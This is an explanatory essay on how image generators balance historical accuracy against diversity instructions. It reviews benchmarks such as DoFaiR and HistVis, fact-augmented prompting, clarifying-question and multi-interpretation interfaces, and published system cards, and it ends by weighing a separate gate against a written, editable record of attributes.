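In 1346, Katherine of Bury ran the royal forge in the Tower of London while her son, the king's smith, was away with the army. Guilds in many medieval towns let a master's widow keep running his workshop, which gave women a regular route into trades such as smithing. The Holkham Bible Picture Book, an English manuscript from about 1330, shows a smith's wife forging the nails for the Crucifixion after her husband claims his hand is injured.

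These examples vary in strength. The manuscript illustrates a legend, so it shows only that the artist could imagine a woman at an anvil. A widow who owned a forge may have managed the business and left the hammering to hired men. Katherine of Bury had an unusual position through her son. Together, the examples make it very likely that some women worked as smiths, but they don't give a proportion.

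The record for "a medieval blacksmith" should allow both genders and include the fact that most were men. For "a widow running her late husband's forge in 1350", the smith in charge is a woman, so the general proportion no longer matters.

### Labels for the majority and for everyone present

A record for a group needs to include at least who made up the majority and who else was there. Wan and colleagues labeled both in DoFaiR, the benchmark they used to measure how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy. It has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event since 1700 and a class of participants, and lists the "dominant" groups and all the groups "involved".

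GPT-4o proposed the events and participants, wrote search queries, and chose labels based on the Wikipedia passages the queries found. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but they were mostly checking the labels against the same passages GPT-4o had used. Their check shows that GPT-4o usually read Wikipedia correctly, but it is weaker evidence that Wikipedia mentioned everyone who was at the events.

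The benchmark uses seven race categories. Involved-group accuracy is the share of the seven that a picture gets right, whether by showing a group that was involved or leaving out one that wasn't. Suppose every signer of a treaty was white, but the picture shows a Black man and an East Asian man among the white signers. Five of the seven categories are right, so the score is 71%.

Like DivBench's recall, this score doesn't measure how many people of each group appear in an image. Adding one woman to a picture of soldiers at Antietam would raise its score for gender from 50% to 100%.

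Pictures that leave groups out can also score well, because the average race entry involves only about 2.3 of the seven groups. White people were involved in 383 of the 600 entries. By these counts, a system that drew only white people for every prompt would score about 72%, higher than any method in the study. The absolute scores therefore mean little, although differences between methods can still be informative.

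### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues tested two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other said anyone could be a participant whatever their skin color or race. They then tried three ways of recovering the lost accuracy. The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. The last column converts the paper's diversity score into the average number of racial groups a picture showed beyond the true number.

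| Prompt | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Extra groups shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| … with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| … with recalled facts | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| … with retrieved facts | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Anyone can be a participant" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
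| … with step-by-step reasoning | 79.1% | 62.9% | 1.6 |
| … with recalled facts | 77.1% | 60.9% | 1.8 |
| … with retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions lowered involved-group accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Adding retrieved facts more than offset this loss. The gender results are harder to trust, because one row of figures is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion.

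The method with facts is called fact-augmented intervention, and it works in three steps:

1. The system asks a language model what the racial makeup of the group was in the historical event. The model either recalls the answer or works it out from Wikipedia passages.
2. The language model summarizes the answer as an instruction for the image model.
3. The system adds this instruction to the prompt, which still contains the diversity instruction.

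Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it did worse than retrieved facts on every measure in the table except one, where they nearly tied. Wan and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a factual goal, which let the language model bypass facts it had already worked out when planning. The fact-augmented method includes a separate question about history, whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants the picture to show.

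That can't be the whole explanation, because recalled facts also come from a separate question, yet they did worse than step-by-step reasoning with the second instruction. Asking about history helped most consistently when the language model had Wikipedia passages to read. But that prompt also told the model to think step by step, so the experiment doesn't show how much the passages would help without the reasoning.

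A more serious problem is that the retrieved facts and the benchmark's labels came from the same kind of Wikipedia search. If Wikipedia leaves out a group that took part, both will probably omit it, and the benchmark will score the omission as correct. The results are good evidence that DALL·E 3 follows historical facts when the prompt includes them, but weaker evidence that a search will find the right facts.

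Even with retrieved facts, the pictures showed about one group too many. Some of the extra groups may be errors by the face-analysis software, which is more likely to mislabel someone in a picture with many faces. Adding facts also makes the prompt longer, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced such distorted pictures from the expanded prompts that Wan and colleagues dropped it from this part of the study.

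These error rates may be out of date, because newer systems such as ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before they generate an image. But they can't determine whether a Viking astronaut should look Norse by searching.

### Everyday scenes with no event to look up

Many prompts about the past don't name an event. *Synthetic History* examines such prompts with HistVis, a dataset that combines 100 ordinary activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. One example is "A person listening to music in the 18th century". SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 30,000.

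No archive records who listened to music in the 18th century, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate the worldwide shares of each gender and race for every activity and period. They could compare its estimates with real statistics only for education, agriculture and work, three of the 20 kinds of activity. Those statistics began in the 19th century and covered gender and continent but not race.

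On these, GPT-4o was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The error was 1.9 points for gender and 8.8 for Europe's share. For the 19th century, the error on Europe's share was 17 points. The estimates of race, and all estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries, were not checked this way. A gate that relied on a language model's estimates should assign them lower confidence for earlier periods.

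The pictures differed from the estimates by much more than these errors. FLUX.1 showed white people in farming scenes about 58 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's estimates. SDXL's pictures of the 17th century were about 93% male. A gate that suspended the diversity intervention for these prompts would leave such defaults in place.

However, part of the gap in race comes from geography. "A person plowing a field in the 18th century" doesn't name a country. A white farmer is accurate for France, but a large set of white farmers is a poor picture of the world's farmers at the time. A system could pick a place first, or ask for one, and then choose an ancestry that fits it. Applying the worldwide percentages to every village would be a mistake.

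The image models also often drew past scenes in the media people used to record them. SDXL drew 93% of its 17th-century scenes in the style of an engraving, and Stable Diffusion 3 drew 86% of them as paintings. When the researchers prompted SDXL for photorealistic pictures and discouraged black and white, 83% of the 17th-century scenes still looked like engravings. Visual style is an open attribute, because the engraved look comes from how people recorded the 17th century, and a scene set then doesn't need it. A user who types "a 17th-century merchant on a video call" may therefore get an engraving without asking for one.

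### When a detector finds a requested spacesuit

*Synthetic History* also tests for anachronisms, meaning objects from the wrong period. A language model reads the prompt and lists objects that might wrongly appear, with a yes-or-no question for each. For music in the 18th century, one question might be whether the person is using headphones. Three vision-language models then answer the questions about the finished picture, and the majority answer is used.

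Stable Diffusion 3 made the most errors of this kind. The detector found at least one anachronism in a quarter of its pictures of the 1930s, compared with fewer than 5% of SDXL's pictures for most centuries. Clothing was the most common problem. Headphones and modern irons were rarer overall, but they often appeared when the activity required equipment, as if "listening to music" had outweighed "18th century".

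To check the detector, the researchers had people judge a sample of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, and kept the answers of 234 participants who passed control questions. The detector agreed with the majority of people 75% of the time. That would be a weak result if most of the pictures had no anachronism. For example, if people found anachronisms in only 20% of the pictures, a detector that never found any would agree with them 80% of the time. Participants also disagreed with each other in some cases, and the three models differed mainly over clothes and backgrounds that had no obvious date.

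The method suits HistVis because none of its prompts includes anything out of period. If the prompt were "a tenth-century Viking in a spacesuit", a language model listing objects foreign to the tenth century would probably include the spacesuit, the vision-language models would correctly identify it, and the detector would count the picture as a failure. A picture that ignored the request and showed a wool tunic would pass. The researchers didn't test such a prompt, and a newer language model might recognize that the user wanted the spacesuit, but the method doesn't require it to.

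If the source field in a partial specification lists the prompt as the source of the spacesuit, the detector should check that the spacesuit is present instead of counting it as an error. It can still check traits whose source is history against the tenth century, for example by checking whether a plastic hair tie is holding the Viking's braids.

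## Asking the user, showing several readings, or using no separate gate

Historical evidence can't settle what a user meant by "a Viking astronaut". A system can ask the user before it draws, or draw more than one reading and let the user choose. It can also leave the choice to the language model that plans the picture, which may now predict the intended meaning well enough that a separate gate adds nothing.

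### Belief graphs

In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) give a detailed design for asking the user. In the system they built, a language model turns the prompt into a belief graph, which records what the finished picture might contain and how likely each possibility is.

The graph lists entities, the things in the picture. Some are in the prompt, some are only likely to appear, and some belong to the background, such as the location or image style. Each entity has a probability of appearing and a set of attributes, and each attribute has a list of possible values with their own probabilities. Relations between entities, such as a plate being on a table, work the same way. In the paper's example, a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph gives a 35% chance that a fork appears and a 9% chance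 that the food is American.

Every item also gets an importance score from 0 to 1, because the kind of breakfast changes the picture more than the kind of wood. To choose a question, the system calculates

score = importance × entropy,

where entropy measures uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values. It is zero when one value is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The system asks about the item with the highest score and offers the likeliest values as multiple-choice answers. It then adds the answer to the prompt and writes a new graph. Users can also edit the graph directly.

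Hahn and colleagues tested this rule against two looser methods. In one, a language model reads the graph and the conversation and writes its own question. In the other, it reads only the conversation and general advice, such as to avoid redundant questions and ask ones that are easy to answer.

In the automatic test, another language model simulated the user, answering 15 questions from a detailed description of a target picture. A vision-language model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the final picture matched the description.

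| How the system chose questions | COCO (everyday photographs) | ImageInWords (realistic and cartoon images) | DesignBench (30 artistic scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| Importance × entropy | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| Language model with graph and conversation | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| Language model with conversation only | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

Asking the user helped a great deal, and the method that did not use the graph did best. The strict rule sometimes wasted a turn on a needless question, such as whether to include a cake that the prompt had already mentioned. The method that used the graph relied too heavily on the importance scores, so it produced poor questions when those scores were wrong.

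Human ratings were less decisive. Raters ranked four pictures, one from each method, by how closely their content matched the target. A picture from one of the three question-asking methods came first in 79% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 75% expected from random ranking, since those methods produced three of the four pictures. The advantage was clearer for style, at 84% to 97%. For content, raters chose the graph-based method more often than the conversation-only method on two of the three datasets, so the graph may be more useful than the automatic scores suggest.

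In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them, and 88% thought the same of a graph of entities. Excluding people who chose the lukewarm answer "could help", the shares fall to about 60% and 53%. The survey measured what people expected from these features, not what they experienced.

None of these tests involved a dispute about history or about who should appear in a picture. The simulated user could always answer because it had a target, but somebody who asks for a Viking astronaut may not have decided what they want. Hahn and colleagues also gave each item a single importance score, although they acknowledge that people differ about what matters. Disputes about race and gender in historical scenes are often entirely about what matters.

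### One question about Roman soldiers

"Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum" shows how the rule can go wrong. The probabilities and importance scores below are made up.

| Item | Possible values | Entropy | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the soldiers are | Ancient legionaries 60%, costumed performers 30%, present-day soldiers 10% | 1.30 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Clothing | Real armor 60%, costume armor 30%, camouflage 10% | 1.30 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
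| State of the Colosseum | Intact 60%, ruined 40% | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Ancestry | Six equally likely values | 2.58 | 0.6 | 1.55 |

The rule picks ancestry because an attribute with many equally likely values has high entropy. But asking about ancestry would reveal little about which century the user has in mind. Ancestry is also largely open under all three readings, so the system can vary it. Unlike a belief graph, a partial specification has a status column that distinguishes attributes the system should vary from those it needs to find out.

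A better rule would count everything an answer settles. Asking who the soldiers are also settles their clothing and the state of the building, so that question is worth about 2.9 points in total (1.30 + 1.04 + 0.58), while asking about ancestry is still worth only 1.55.

The best single question is therefore "Ancient legionaries, today's costumed performers, or present-day soldiers?" The shorter "Ancient or present-day?" would leave the system to guess between performers and modern troops, and the more likely guess would be wrong for 10% of all users. "Do you want historical accuracy?" is even worse, because someone who wants performers in convincing armor might well say yes.

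Asking takes up every user's time, including the 60% who would have received the right picture anyway. Suppose the question takes five seconds to answer, while a wrong picture takes 30 seconds to notice, explain and replace. Guessing "ancient" then loses each user 12 seconds on average (0.4 × 30), so the system should ask. If the prompt had included "in AD 80" and only 2% of users still wanted something else, guessing would lose 0.6 seconds on average, so the system should guess. With these figures, asking saves time only when the best guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

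Better editing tools raise that threshold. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), users can now change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. This makes a wrong helmet easy to fix. Editing helps less with a wrong reading of the Colosseum prompt, because the people, the armor and the building all have to change.

This calculation holds only if the user notices the mistake. A pupil who wants legionaries for a school report may not realize that the ruined walls behind them are wrong. In that case, asking first is worth more than the calculation in seconds shows. When a program generates thousands of pictures overnight, though, there is nobody to ask.

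### Competing interpretations

A system can avoid asking the user by drawing each likely reading and labeling the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make up to eight images from one prompt, enough to show three kinds of Roman soldier. The user then picks from the images, which may be easier than answering a question for someone who hasn't decided what they want.

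Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a more confrontational version in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*. They drew on agonistic pluralism, a political theory that treats conflict as a permanent and useful part of democracy. On this view, a developer should show users what people disagree about instead of choosing one standard of diversity as correct for everyone.

The researchers compared four interfaces, all using the same small image model:

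- The plain interface drew the prompt as written.
- The diversity interface first had a language model rewrite the prompt, following an allegedly leaked DALL·E instruction to vary people's descent and gender.
- The suggestion interface offered more detailed versions of the prompt.
- The agonistic interface offered interpretations based on controversial Wikipedia pages.

To find those pages, the agonistic interface divided each page's number of edits by its number of editors, because a page that a few people change repeatedly is often disputed. A language model then wrote interpretations meant to challenge what an average person would picture. Each came with a source, a sample image and a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...". Users had to wait three seconds after opening an interpretation before they could accept it.

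Twenty-nine students at one American university each made a collage of ten pictures about a subject such as World War II or "a gun owner". They started with the plain interface, then used the other three in varying order to replace any they wanted to improve on. Two of the researchers interviewed them and coded their reasons for adding each picture.

| Interface | Pictures replaced per person | Picture matched what the person already intended | Added to show an underrepresented side of the subject |
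|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not applicable | 98% | 26% |
| Diversity rewriting | 1.7 | 95% | 24% |
| Suggestions | 2.9 | 90% | 38% |
| Agonistic | 3.1 | 67% | 45% |

The last column is the most relevant to a diversity intervention. Rewriting prompts for diversity didn't lead people to choose more pictures for the sake of diversity, but offering interpretations with reasons did. The numbers are small, with 1.7 pictures from each of 29 people, or about 50 in total. The paper's introduction gives different values for two of these figures, 48% for the agonistic interface and 28% for diversity rewriting, but the gap is about the same.

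The interviews suggest why. One participant complained that diverse pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if modern people had been "slapped into the wrong time period". Another, who was making a collage about "the signing of the Declaration of Independence", objected to the racially varied signers from the diversity interface. The agonistic interface also produced people who weren't white, but it presented them as signers of Haiti's declaration, and the participant welcomed this as a correction of a narrow assumption. A third hesitated to include women of color in a collage about women's suffrage because many American suffrage leaders were racist, but changed their mind after seeing an interpretation about Black women who led their own suffrage organizations.

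In these cases the successful pictures showed a different event or different participants, with their own historical facts, rather than altering a fixed attribute. Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers should provide context instead of simply trading diversity against factual accuracy. But that works only where there is another historical event or group to show, and it gives a developer no reason to vary the signers in Philadelphia.

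Much of the benefit may also come from having a choice. When participants ranked the interfaces by how much control they felt, 86% placed the agonistic interface above diversity rewriting, and 92% placed the suggestion interface above diversity rewriting. The agonistic and suggestion interfaces didn't differ significantly in ratings of control or appropriateness. The agonistic one was better at making people rethink how they pictured a subject, which is worthwhile in a classroom but perhaps not when making a party invitation. Some participants rejected its pictures as unfamiliar, or preferred the suggestions because they went beyond strict realism.

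The subjects covered identity, history and politics, but not fantasy or alternate history. A search for controversies about "a Viking astronaut" would probably find pages about Vikings and miss the ambiguity in the prompt. For mixed prompts, a developer could borrow the idea of attaching a reason to each picture and have the language model propose the readings. For this prompt, "The astronaut is a Norse seafarer" and "The astronaut is a modern person in Viking-themed gear" would be enough.

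### What OpenAI and Google have published

In 2023, OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 described a written instruction to vary the people in a picture. The company's 2025 addendum for GPT-4o puts more emphasis on results and includes a test for what OpenAI calls "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The test uses prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person" and measures how often the people match the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%.

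GPT-4o also showed a wider range of people when the prompt left race and gender open. For prompts that asked for one person, such as "a doctor", the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67%. For 85% of these prompts, 20 attempts produced people of more than one race, up from 52%. Gender variety improved less, as men still made up 79% of the individuals, and for 54% of the prompts all 20 attempts showed the same gender.

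The addendum also has a clear rule for mixed prompts that specify someone's race or gender. The model should follow them even when the result is historically inaccurate, so a user who asks for a Black George Washington should get one. This matches a partial specification in which the prompt overrides history, but it doesn't help with a Viking astronaut whose race and gender the user hasn't mentioned.

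Two later OpenAI documents, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the card for Images 2.5, report tests of sexual, violent, political and other sensitive content. Neither reports a test of demographic range or historical accuracy, so they don't show whether reasoning and web search have improved on GPT-4o's results.

Google promotes historical accuracy without publishing a comparable test for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for a later model, both list "historically accurate scenes" among the models' capabilities. Both state that the models are still limited in world knowledge and factuality, and neither reports who appears in the models' pictures. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (May 2025) says that specialist teams evaluated "representation".

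The closest figure in the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card is a rating for the factual accuracy of infographics, which rose from 1074 to 1114 with reasoning and search turned on. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the version with both turned on would win about 56% of direct comparisons. A Google product manager quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that the company's Nano Banana 2 model uses web images to depict specific subjects more accurately. Accuracy on infographics doesn't show that a model can judge which facts apply to a scene such as a costume party.

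Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* says that people who write creative prompts may want something imaginative, while those who ask for information probably want facts. It also says that Gemini shouldn't make assumptions about users' intent, and that it may ask a follow-up question when there is no clear answer. Drawing a single picture of a Viking astronaut requires some assumption about what the user wants, so the general principle of not assuming intent favors asking or showing several readings.

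### The case for leaving it to the planning model

Suppose a user writes a children's story with a chatbot about a Norse girl who travels through time, then types "now draw the Viking astronaut". The language model that plans the picture can use the whole story to describe a girl with Norse features in a modern spacesuit. A separate gate might output only a confidence of 0.6, or a record that marks gender as open because the last message doesn't mention it. Giving the gate the whole conversation would help, but its output would still leave out most of what the planning model could use.

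The gate may also be the weaker of the two models if the developer picks a small one to save money. It could then override a correct interpretation of the prompt by the larger model.

Two results support this view. The conversation-only method of Hahn and colleagues got better automatic scores than the methods using a structured record. GPT-4o reduced both over-diversification and under-diversification compared with DALL·E 3, and OpenAI didn't describe a historical-context gate. The company planned to reduce the remaining skew through further training, such as with more varied examples. It may have used a gate without mentioning it, but nothing in the addendum suggests that the model needed one.

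However, GPT-4o scored 97% on prompts with a predictable answer. OpenAI chose prompts for which everyone in the picture should have the same expected attributes, so the test contains no Viking astronauts or costume parties. A model that avoids historical errors may also still produce too little variety elsewhere, as most of the models in DivBench did.

### The case for a written record

Without a gate, the planning model still has to decide which attributes are fixed, but the developer may see only the picture. If all the guests at a Viking costume party are white, the planning model may have treated their ancestry as fixed, or the image model may have ignored an instruction to vary it. A written record of the planning model's decisions lets the developer tell which happened.

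It also makes testing easier. After updating the language model, a developer can rerun thousands of prompts and review only the records that changed, without generating any pictures. Testing from pictures alone would require many pictures for each prompt, because a single set of white guests could be due to chance.

A visible record also makes correction easier. A user who sees "Ancestry: Scandinavian" beside the astronaut can change it to "any" and keep the spacesuit and braids. Without the record, the user has to guess which words in the prompt caused the problem.

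Anyone with access can read the reasoning that the planning model writes out, but Hahn and colleagues cite research that questions whether such explanations reflect how a model reached its answer. A partial specification has the same weakness if the model writes it separately from the picture. It becomes reliable evidence only when the system builds the final prompt from it, so that changing a row changes what the image model receives.

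An incorrect record can also do harm. The two-step test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that an explicit step can make good corrections more effective and mistakes more damaging.

The planning model could write the record itself, using the whole conversation, and then draw from it. This removes the small gate that might override a better model, but keeps a record that people can check and edit. The results from Hahn and colleagues don't count against this arrangement, because even their conversation-only method produced a belief graph that users could edit, though it didn't use the graph to choose its questions.

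The record would need a notes field as well as its fixed rows, because "she is the girl from the story, six months older" doesn't fit under clothing, ancestry or gender.
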